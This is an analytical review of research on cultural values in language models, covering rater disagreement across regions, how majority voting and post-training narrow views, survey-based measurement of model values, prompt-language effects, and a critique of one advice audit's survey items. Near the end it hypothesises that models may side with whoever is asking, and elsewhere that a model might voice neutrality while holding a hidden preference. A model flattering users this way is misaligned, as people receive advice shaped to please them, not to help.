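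In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest tests of whether raters in different regions judge offensiveness differently. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions with at least 500 raters each, and set limits on age and gender so that no one group dominated. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half received a definition of extremely offensive language and half used their own. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on obviously harmless comments. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings from every region.

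To see whether regions had distinct views, the researchers divided the agreement among a region's raters by their agreement with raters elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that raters agree with others in their region no more than with people outside it. The ratio was 1.36 in Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 in North America and 1.22 in Western Europe, but only 1.04 in the Indian cultural sphere and 1.00 in the Sinosphere, the countries historically influenced by China. Agreement within regions was low throughout, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

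Raters also answered a questionnaire about their moral values, and Davani and colleagues used the answers to sort them into six groups. One group had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, while another had 0.75. Shared values can therefore matter more than shared geography, but they don't always produce agreement about what is offensive.

The regions disagreed most about comments on religious and sexual groups. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. This split does not fit a scale from individualism to collectivism. It may also be unreliable, because each region had only about four raters per comment, so one changed vote could change a region's result, and Davani and colleagues chose this example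 because the regions disagreed so much.

The study may understate cultural differences because all the comments were in English and every rater had to read English well. English comments contain little of the abuse specific to other places, and the study's questions left out topics such as caste.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Differences between countries might really be differences in age, gender or ethnicity, so they looked for safety datasets that record both a rater's demographics and location. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight did, including D3CODE. For each, they fitted a model of roughly this form:

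Rating = average + demographic effects + cultural zone + rater's own severity + item's own severity + chance

The cultural zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map. Adding them improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for demographics, but the improvement was small. Most of the difference in strictness between raters is personal, and zones reduced the unexplained differences between raters by an average of 4.6%. About half of that reduction comes from one dataset in which each culture's raters judged different images, which makes culture hard to separate from content. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%.

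Small average effects can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quarters and counted the items that raters from exactly one quarter would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets, these were 10% to 14% of items. One example is a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. None of the eight raters from secular countries that favour self-expression found it harmful, but all five from traditional ones did.

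The 10% figure is probably too high. An item can qualify under the formula if two of three raters from one quarter call it unsafe and none of three from another does. Ordinary disagreement between individuals would produce some such results even if culture had no effect. With a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%.

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters. If a model could imitate people from each part of the world, developers could get diverse ratings cheaply. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models. On D3CODE's comments, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always predicts "unsafe".

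Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among helpful answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country, but the five countries differed little from one another. Recruiting raters by nationality would therefore capture little of the disagreement about such answers, though it seems more useful for contested subjects such as religion and sexuality.

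### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to compare two replies to the marriage dilemma. Reply 1 tells the writer to follow their own feelings, and reply 2 advises giving real weight to the family's judgment. Of the 70 raters in country A, 80% prefer reply 1, while 80% of the 30 raters in country B prefer reply 2.

| Raters | Prefer reply 1 | Prefer reply 2 |
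| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 from country A | 56 | 14 |
| 30 from country B | 6 | 24 |
| All 100 | 62 | 38 |

Reply 1 wins by 62 to 38. If the developer keeps only the winner, the dataset records that reply 1 is better, but not that 24 of the 30 people from country B disagreed. After 1,000 similar questions, the dataset contains 1,000 votes for personal choice and none for the family, even though only 62% of people favored personal choice.

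The result depends on how many raters the developer hired from each country. With 30 raters from A and 70 from B, reply 2 would win by the same 62 to 38, although nobody had changed their mind. The vote also discards the views of the 14 people in country A who sided with the family. They make up over a third of the dissenters, and their views would still be left out if each country had a separate model.

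### What post-training does to the range of views

Keeping all 100 votes does not fully solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the ideal result of this process is:

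New probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the training pressure, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. If a reward model learned the 62–38 split perfectly, the gap between the two rewards would be ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Suppose the language model originally gave each reply half the time. With β at 1, reply 1 would appear 62% of the time after training, matching the raters. With β at 5 it would appear 92% of the time, and with β at 10 over 99%. Strong training can therefore turn a modest majority into near-certainty even when every rater's vote is counted.

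Dierking and colleagues tested this kind of narrowing on real models. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. One question was whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. They trained twelve versions of each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), one towards each end of each dimension. They kept 1,536 questions out of training, including every question about work and family, to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

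They then measured three things: which answer a model chose by default, whether it could follow an instruction to take either side, and whether it could recognise which answer belonged to which side. The results for Llama-3.1, after training on example answers, were drastic:

| Share of unseen questions on which the model | Before | After one-sided training | After extra training in recognition |
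| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first row shows the intended effect of the training. The second is more worrying, because a user who explicitly asked for the other perspective would no longer get it. The trained model usually could not identify which answer fit that perspective. Brief training in matching answers to perspectives restored this ability, and the model mostly kept its new default.

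The loss was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction, Llama's score for arguing against its training fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leans towards the side the user requested. The near-total failure in the table is therefore partly specific to multiple-choice questions, the format used in training.

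In a test similar to the majority-vote example, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on simulated populations that favoured one side on 100%, 75% or 55% of questions. Under the strongest pressure, the resulting language models chose the majority side 92%, 93% and 70% of the time. Dissent on a quarter of questions therefore made no noticeable difference. The dissent was spread randomly across questions, but real minorities tend to disagree about particular subjects, so a real reward model might learn more from them.

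This is causal evidence, since only the training changed. But the training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say they do not mean to describe deployed models, whose developers combine many goals. The narrowing also occurred in both directions, with training towards collectivism making models collectivist and training towards individualism making them individualist. The experiment shows how post-training could entrench a cultural leaning, but not which leaning commercial post-training instils.

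Released models seem to share a cultural leaning. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 models, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the human participants had preferences within the range that the models covered. That figure excludes cases where a participant chose an ordinary Llama answer over the specially written ones, so it may exaggerate people's dissatisfaction. In Hindi, some models moved towards tradition and security, which might be due to Hindi training text or to lighter post-training in Hindi.

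Such uniformity also limits what raters can express, because they can choose only among the answers they see. A rater who would prefer a religious reply to a message about grief cannot express that preference if all four options are secular. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

They tested the consequences by trying to train models towards each set of values, using the same questions and the same AI judge but different sets of candidate answers. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals little more often than chance. With four deliberately varied answers written by one model, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge sometimes made mistakes, but it was the same in every condition, so the difference must come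 from the candidate answers. Hiring raters from more countries will achieve little if they all have to choose among near-identical answers.

### What evaluation sets leave out

Tests determine which of a model's failures its developers notice, although they do not put values into the model directly. Most benchmarks favour English and Western culture, according to Mihalcea and colleagues, and few cover sign languages or unwritten languages. Reading tests can depend on knowledge of Western literature, and standard tests for prejudice in language models use associations that psychologists first studied in the West.

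None of the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined balanced its raters by culture together with age, gender and ethnicity. D3CODE came closest, balancing age and gender within regions but not recording ethnicity. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the countries with especially few raters were those that combine traditional values with self-expression and those that combine secular values with a focus on security. A developer using these datasets could record a good safety score without learning much about how people in those countries would judge the model. It is unknown how often this has led a company to release a model it would otherwise have fixed.

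Newer tests try to judge answers by local standards. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, raters decide whether an answer encourages harm, danger or illegal acts given local law and social context. The same answer can therefore be rated safe in one country and unsafe in another, which a single worldwide label cannot show. The rater groups are still small. India had twelve raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, so two raters can deadlock a verdict for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

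## Value questionnaires given to language models

Researchers usually place a language model on the scale from individualism to collectivism by giving it a questionnaire written for people. They are measuring *cultural alignment*, or how closely a model's answers match the values common in a given culture. The method is cheap and produces scores that look just like a country's. But it assumes that a model has fairly stable values, and later tests have partly undermined that assumption.

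### How a model takes a survey

Luther and Brown (2025) followed the usual procedure in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. They gave eight models the Values Survey Module (VSM), the 24-question survey behind Hofstede's country scores. They told each model that it was "an average person answering a survey question" and asked the questions one at a time, allowing only a number from 1 to 5 in reply. They ran the survey 50 times per model, with the randomness setting at its maximum so that the answers would vary as they do in a population. They then averaged the 50 answers to each question and used Hofstede's formulas to calculate six scores for each model, as though it were a country.

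The study compared a model with a real country by adding up their differences on all six dimensions. A total of 90 or less, an average of at most 15 points per dimension, counted as strong alignment. The study then repeated the survey with cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country, for example "You are an average person from Japan". Across six countries and one version that named no country, each model gave 8,400 answers.

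Surveying one model 50 times is different from surveying 50 people. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 42 on individualism when the prompt named no country, and also when asked to answer as an average American, Japanese or French person. When asked to answer as an average Iranian, Indian or Chinese person, it scored 7. The 35-point difference equals the number by which the scoring formula multiplies each gap between answers, so a one-point change in the answer to a single question, repeated in all 50 surveys, would produce it.

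The constant in the formula is harmless within a single study, but it matters when scores from different studies are compared. Luther and Brown chose their constants to centre the models' scores on 50, then compared these scores with Hofstede's published ones, which do not share those constants. If a model scores 104 and the United States 91, the model is not necessarily more individualist than Americans. The scores can be used to rank the models against one another, but not to detect a leaning that all the models share.

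It is also unclear whose values the answers represent. Luther and Brown reworded some questions to be about "the average person" so that the models would respond. The values a model attributes to an average person may differ from those it applies when it gives advice.

### The early studies

In 2023, Cao and colleagues were among the first to use the method. They gave Hofstede's survey to a single GPT model in five languages, according to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Later researchers cite the study as evidence that models lean towards WEIRD societies.

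*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys. All five models gave answers that resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt, a method called cultural prompting, brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to that country's values for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

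### Scores when the prompt names no country

The newer VSM studies cover more developers. These are Luther and Brown's results for the eight models when the prompt named no country:

| Model | Developer based in | Individualism | Distance from the United States, all six dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 104 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 80 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 78 | 87 |
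| GPT-4.1 | United States | 77 | 108 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 45 | 195 |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | 42 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 26 | 114 |
| Mistral Large | France | 7 | 192 |

Five models were closest to the United States among the six countries in the study. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six. The two most individualist models were Chinese.

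Claude Opus 4 scored low on individualism, but its overall profile was closer to the United States' than to any other country's because it matched the United States on the other five dimensions.

The result also depends on which individualism score is used for the United States. The study's distances match Hofstede's original score of 91. Replacing only that score with The Culture Factor's current score of 60 raises DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States from 52 to 83 and lowers Claude Opus 4's from 114 to 83. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had looked by far the most American, would then tie with Claude Opus 4, which scored 78 points lower on individualism.

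The scores are at least repeatable when the questions are worded the same way, though different wording may still change them. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown gave the same survey to five of these models, this time with 20 runs each. After we subtract the different constants used in the two studies, each model's English individualism scores from the two studies are within 11 points of each other.

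### What cultural prompting changes

Cultural prompting brought most models somewhat closer to the countries it named. Luther and Brown added up each model's distances from the six countries before and after. The total fell for seven of the eight models, by between 4% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for Mistral Large, but rose by 38% for Llama 3.1. (Luther and Brown's own percentages differ because they divide by the later total instead of the earlier one.)

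Naming a country in the prompt moved the models' answers closer to that country's for the United States, India, Japan and China, but not for Iran. Naming France moved the answers further from France's on average, and every model answering as a French person was closer to the United States than to France.

Some models exaggerated national differences. GPT-5 scored 88 on individualism when answering as an average American and −4 as an average Japanese person. That gap of 92 points is about twice the one in Hofstede's original scores. The gap was 25 points for GPT-4.1 and zero for Llama 3.1, while Mistral Large scored Japan as more individualist than the United States. These gaps do not depend on the constant. They suggest that the models portray Japan very differently, and GPT-5's portrayal looks like an extreme form of the old stereotype.

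Sukiennik and colleagues found the opposite tendency. They gave the VSM to ten models, five American and five Chinese, and had them answer as average people from 20 countries and in each of 20 languages. When they averaged the answers across models, the scores for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while real countries' scores differ far more. The averaging may have hidden exaggerations in opposite directions by different models. Most of the models were also a generation older than GPT-5.

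If a model gives middling answers for everyone, it will seem to understand any country whose real scores are middling. India came out best on simple distance for this reason. To correct for it, Sukiennik and colleagues used a ratio:

Deviation ratio = country's average distance from the all-country average ÷ models' average error for that country

Suppose a country's real scores differ from the all-country average by 20 points on average. A model that always gave the all-country average would be wrong by 20 points for that country, so its ratio would be 1. A model that was wrong by 10 points would have a ratio of 2.

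The United States had a ratio of 1.99, compared with 1.13 for Germany and 0.87 for China. Bangladesh had the lowest, at 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries were below 1, which means the models portrayed them less accurately than a single average profile for all countries would have. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that the amount of web content in each language explains much of the ranking, but the correlation depends heavily on the United States, which is far ahead of the other countries on both measures.

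The studies also disagree about which values models portray well. Luther and Brown found that models matched real countries most closely on individualism, but Sukiennik and colleagues found individualism one of the harder dimensions to match, along with masculinity and indulgence.

### English and Chinese

Changing the language of the prompt is another way to look for cultural leanings. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, six models answered in English and in Chinese, both with and without an instruction to be an average person from China. Their individualism scores were:

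| Model | English | Chinese | English, as a person from China | Chinese, as a person from China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 64 | 43 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 103 | 10 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 82 | −6 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 94 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 43 | 34 | 47 |

Switching to Chinese lowered four models' scores and raised two, including GPT-4o's by 33 points. Naming China in an English prompt lowered all six. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 96 to 10 when an English prompt named China, but hardly changed when a Chinese prompt did. Naming a culture and writing in its language are clearly different interventions. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers 600 questions and 12 languages, draws a similar distinction for advice about relationships and reports that the effects vary substantially between models.

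The study by Lu and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour used other measures and found a more regular pattern, with both GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 giving more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English. Each model answered each measure 100 times in each language, according to Dolan (2026) in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. Some measures asked for agreement with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. In another, the models chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues.

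Only half of the study is about individualism. The rest is about cognitive style, such as whether a model judges it logically valid to argue that cigarettes are healthy because they are made from plants and all things made from plants are healthy. The models were more likely to accept such arguments in English. This may be a real cultural difference in reasoning, but it is distinct from individualism, since someone can reject the argument and still put their own goals before their family's.

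When Sun and Wang tried to replicate the study with eight newer models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, they found almost no overall effect of language. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. Their replacement for the collectivism scales has little to do with loyalty to a group. It asks models to judge how likely situations are to improve, for example whether two people in conflict will get on better over time.

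In another experiment, Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction made the English answers resemble the Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have removed the difference they were looking for. They tested the overlapping circles more directly, and there ERNIE's answers still differed by language but those of the other seven models did not. Their results are good evidence that the language effect does not extend to every model and task, but weaker evidence against the original finding about collectivism.

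Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran eight tasks with GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and two image generators. The tasks produced 18 comparisons with known differences between East Asians and North Americans. Differences by the model's country of origin matched the human pattern in seven comparisons, and differences by prompt language matched it in eight. Two of the eight language matches were closely related to individualism, and both came from a task that asked why an employee was always late. The models gave more weight to the individual in English and to the group in Chinese, which matches the human pattern.

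Lu and Zhang told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards compare a difference with the ordinary variation between people. A model's answers vary only between repeated runs, and that variation can be small, so even a slight difference may count as a substantial effect.

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, GPT-4o rated the same person's depression at 68.2 on average when the key message was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. The 1.5-point gap was highly statistically significant and amounted to about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a small to medium effect in people. GPT-4o also gave a higher rating when the person lived in China than when they lived in the United States, so the Chinese language and the Chinese setting shifted its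 answers in opposite directions.

### Are Chinese models more collectivist?

If developers pass on their country's values, Chinese models should be more collectivist than American ones. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) conclude that models reflect the values of their country of origin. To avoid artificial survey questions, they collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with each. Agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory, for example, counted as strongly collectivist.

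The main comparison leaves out every statement on which the American and Chinese models gave the same response, which makes the difference look much larger than it is. Suppose the two groups respond alike to 90 of 100 statements. On the other ten, the American models take the individualist side seven times and the Chinese models three times. The groups are then 40 percentage points apart on those ten statements, but four points apart on all 100.

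Negru and colleagues also report averages for all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 (collectivist) to +2 (individualist):

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

All four models are slightly individualist in both languages. When the American models are tested in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, the American pair averages 0.25 and the Chinese pair 0.13, a difference of 3% of the scale's width. In English, DeepSeek is more individualist than GPT-4.1. The labels are also uncertain. Models from the same four families classified the responses as individualist or not, and when four people checked a sample, their scores on this dimension differed from one another by an average of 1.2 points.

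The other studies do not support a simple national pattern either. The two DeepSeek models were the most individualist of the eight that Luther and Brown tested. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models portrayed American values better than Chinese ones, and even better than American models did. By contrast, *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot had distinct cultural perspectives. Hu and colleagues cite some earlier work in which Chinese models scored higher on collectivism and some in which they were closer to American values.

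Part of the disagreement is about what counts as individualism. The VSM measures it with questions about an ideal job, Negru and colleagues with opinions on public policy, and Lu and colleagues with statements about loyalty to a group. A model could easily be individualist on the first two and collectivist on the third. The studies also apply the label "Chinese models" to systems from different companies, and DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE may differ from one another. The evidence does not justify predicting a model's individualism from its developer's nationality.

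### How much the format matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the questionnaire method. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied only the presentation. The answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and in reverse order in another. Models had to reply sometimes with just a number and sometimes with the full text of the answer.

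Khan and colleagues used a yardstick based on people's answers to the same questions, the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each question had four possible answers, so adjacent answers were 0.33 apart. If about a third of a model's answers moved one step in the same direction, its average would shift by about one standard deviation. Changes of format often had a larger effect.

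This is a serious problem for any study that uses one format and attributes the result to culture. However, the order of the answers affects people too, and the comparison would be more informative if Khan and colleagues had measured how much it changed people's responses.

The researchers also tested a task closer to real use. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then judged the letters as if hiring. For individualism, it made no significant difference whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, or whether they had to give reasons. The number of points on the rating scale had a small but significant effect of 0.069.

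The model's assigned role had a much larger effect, 0.293. Khan and colleagues treat a change of role as trivial, because a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach should agree on what makes a good letter. But some of this effect may be a sensible response to context, because the instructions differed in more than the job title. The manager worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could be a reason to prefer a different kind of applicant.

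They next tested whether a score on one of Hofstede's dimensions predicts the rest. They sorted 65 countries into groups using all six dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the results were close to chance, both for real countries and for models imitating them. One can therefore infer little from a model's individualism about whether it resembles the United States in other ways. Claude Opus 4's scores also suggest this.

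Cultural prompting did badly in tests by Khan and colleagues, who measured how far models' answers were from those of people in 15 countries and divided this by how far the countries were from one another. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model imitating Nigerians was about as far from their answers as one country typically is from another. The ratio was 6.14 with a standard prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using half of the questions and the human answers to them. Even with the optimised prompt, a country's answers were typically closer to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate its people.

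The ratio may exaggerate the failure. A model picks one answer, whereas a country's position is presumably an average over many people. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.50 on a question, and a model imitating the first chooses "agree", worth 0.33. The model is 0.12 from the first country, while the countries are only 0.05 apart, so the ratio is 2.4. Yet "agree" may be the most common answer in both countries, and many citizens would be just as far from the average. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that much of the error came from the particular prompt.

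In their last test, Khan and colleagues examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The researchers who made that claim had forced the model to choose between saving people from one country and people from another. Khan and colleagues gave it pairs drawn from 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one.

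The test shows that adding one option can determine whether a study reports a bias. It does not establish that GPT-4o values all lives equally. The model's developer may have trained it to express neutrality on such questions, and an underlying preference could still affect a decision where neutrality is impossible. The same caution applies to the VSM, on which models can choose the middle answer to every question.

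Some findings recur despite these problems. Tao and colleagues used national value surveys and English prompts, Luther and Brown used questions about work, and Zhang and colleagues, in the study of 21 models described earlier, used answers to everyday requests. All three found that most models lean towards Western or secular, self-expressive values when the prompt is in English and names no culture. Unrelated quirks of format would be unlikely to produce the same leaning each time. Results on individualism in particular are less consistent, and models from a single developer can be 50 points apart on the same survey.

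Khan and colleagues accept that the method may work in narrower cases. They write that their study "should not be understood as showing that [evaluations of cultural alignment] are fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and have others try to overturn the results by changing the format.

### From answers to behaviour

A questionnaire score reasonably summarizes how one version of a model answers certain questions in a certain wording and language. It can show whether an update changed those answers, or whether a model portrays Japan in a caricatured way. Researchers can make the summary more reliable by repeating the survey in several formats and reporting how much the results vary.

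It is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its score on a value questionnaire. When a person says that family matters more than work, the answer draws on experience of both. A model has no such experience, and the questionnaire may also have been in its training data, since many of these scales are public. Sun and Wang raise this possibility about the scales that Lu and colleagues used.

Studies that directly compare models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour give mixed results. Lu and colleagues found that a model's recommendations could shift along with its scores. GPT preferred the insurance slogan "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and one about the family's future when asked in Chinese. But Negru and colleagues describe a study by Kharchenko and colleagues that covered 36 combinations of country and language. In it, models could tell opposing cultural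 values apart but did not apply them consistently when giving advice, even when the prompt named the user's country.

The gap is especially wide for the VSM. DeepSeek-V3.1's individualism score of 104 comes from its answers to four questions about an ideal job. None of them is about who should choose a spouse, so the score is a poor predictor of what the model would tell someone whose relatives are already planning their wedding.

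## Audits of what models advise, write and depict

Some researchers give a model a task, such as advising on a marriage, replying to an offer of coffee or drawing a wedding, and score what it produces. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but researchers still need a baseline to judge whether advice is "too individualist". A broad 2026 audit of advice went wrong on this comparison.

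### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including the one about the match the family favours. In others, a student wants to leave a degree their parents borrowed to pay for, a husband expects his new wife to give up her career, and an eldest child with ageing parents has a job offer abroad. The rest concern an unhappy marriage, a manager's bad decision, a doctor's advice, therapy the family considers shameful, a religious event that clashes with work, and a relative who is harming other people.

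The imagined users came from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States. For every country except the United States, the models answered three versions of each dilemma. The first was in the country's language and did not name the country, the second added a sentence such as "I am from India" in that language, and the third was in English with the same sentence. The United States had only one version, which was in English and named no country. The models gave 840 replies in total.

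Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit used the average. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges knew the user's country but did not see the dilemma, so they had to infer it from the reply.

Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for local values, based on the World Values Survey, from each score. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice seemed more individualist than the population. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the models' training data. The gap was about +0.9 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and +0.46 for Gemini.

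### The wrong survey questions

The audit's figures for local values come from five survey items, which it labels authority, gender, divorce, obedience and religion. The official list of questions in the World Values Survey (2023) shows that only the last label is right:

| Label in the audit | What the item is about | Dilemmas compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government | Choice of degree, manager, doctor |
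| Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities | Career after marriage |
| Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women | Job abroad, harmful relative |
| Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion in life | Therapy, religious event |

The audit therefore used the wrong measure for eight of the ten dilemmas. For example, it compared advice to a wife whose husband wants her to stop working with how much her compatriots trust universities. Mexico gets the most individualist value possible on "authority", and in the World Values Survey (2024) 54.1% of Mexicans said they had no confidence at all in their government. But someone can distrust the government and still think it rude to contradict a doctor. Germany gets the highest value on "obedience" because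 88% of Germans in the World Values Survey (2023) disagreed that men make better executives.

Perhaps the question numbers are misprints and the figures come from the right items after all. A calculation rules this out for "divorce". Item Q45 asks people whether greater respect for authority in the future would be a good thing (1), something they wouldn't mind (2) or a bad thing (3). In Nigeria, 90.6% of people in the World Values Survey (2024) called it a good thing, and the average answer was 1.10. In Japan, 80.6% of those in the World Values Survey (2023) called it a bad thing, and the average was 2.79. The American average, from the World Values Survey (2024), was 1.56. The audit converts such averages to its five-point scale with this formula:

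Local value = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If Nigeria is the lowest and Japan the highest, the United States gets 2.10, the same figure the audit gives for American views on "divorce".

The calculation also reveals a second mistake. The paper says that a value of 1.00 or 5.00 means a country's average is at the lowest or highest end of the answer scale. But Nigeria's average could be at the end of the scale only if every Nigerian respondent had given the same answer, and nearly a tenth did not. Under the paper's rule, Nigeria would get 1.20 and Japan 4.59, not 1.00 and 5.00 as printed. The audit seems to have put the lowest-scoring country at 1 and the highest-scoring one at 5.

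So the two numbers in the subtraction measure different things. A judge's 5 means that the advice is strongly individualist, while a local value of 5 means only that no other country scored higher on that item. Their difference would have no clear meaning even if the survey questions had been the right ones.

The local values used as the yardstick also largely determined the results for individual countries. Japan's local value is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas. Since no reply can score above 5, advice on those four could only match the yardstick or look too collectivist. Nigeria's local value is 1.00 on the two marriage dilemmas, so advice there could only match it or look too individualist. The advice differed little between the two countries, averaging 3.91 for Nigeria and 3.68 for Japan, while their local values averaged 2.05 and 4.11. The difference in local values therefore accounts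 for about nine-tenths of the difference between Nigeria's large positive gap and Japan's negative one.

Jeripity Venkata checked the choice of items by using GPT-4o to match each dilemma with one of the five items, and the results agreed for seven of the ten dilemmas. But if GPT-4o was given only the items' labels, this check could not have revealed that the labels were wrong.

The gaps the audit reports between the models' advice and local values are therefore unsupported, including the gap for Japan, and they are not evidence in the dispute over how collectivist Japanese people are. The models' advice may still differ from what people in these countries believe. A better test could use the survey's questions on whether divorce is justifiable, whether children should learn obedience, and whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent. Even these questions measure general opinions,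 and people may advise a troubled friend differently.

### What the judges' scores still show

The judges' scores, which do not depend on the yardstick, averaged 3.8 on a scale where 3 is balanced. The average was above 3 for every country and version except Hindi prompts that named India, so the judges considered most of the advice individualist.

Scores also varied by topic. Adding the local values back to the published gaps gives averages of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for the manager. The models supported people against their families much more strongly than against their bosses. Jeripity Venkata suggests that they learned this caution about bosses from professional advice, which tends to recommend working within the hierarchy.

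Another possible explanation for the high scores is that the models side with whoever is asking. In most of the dilemmas, which Jeripity Venkata describes as symmetric, the writer clearly leans towards the individualist option. The student hates the degree, the wife does "not want to give up my career", and the person with anxiety feels a genuine need for help. A model that sided with the user would look individualist on all three. To test this, the audit would need some reversed cases, such as a woman who wants to accept her family's choice of husband while her friends urge her to hold out for love. If the models supported her too, they would be favouring the user's wishes, whatever those were.

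A model could also give some of this advice for reasons other than individualism. A doctor has already recommended therapy to the person with anxiety, so encouraging them to go is also ordinary medical advice. Advice to report a relative who is harming strangers puts the wider community ahead of the family, which makes it hard to place on a scale from individualist to collectivist.

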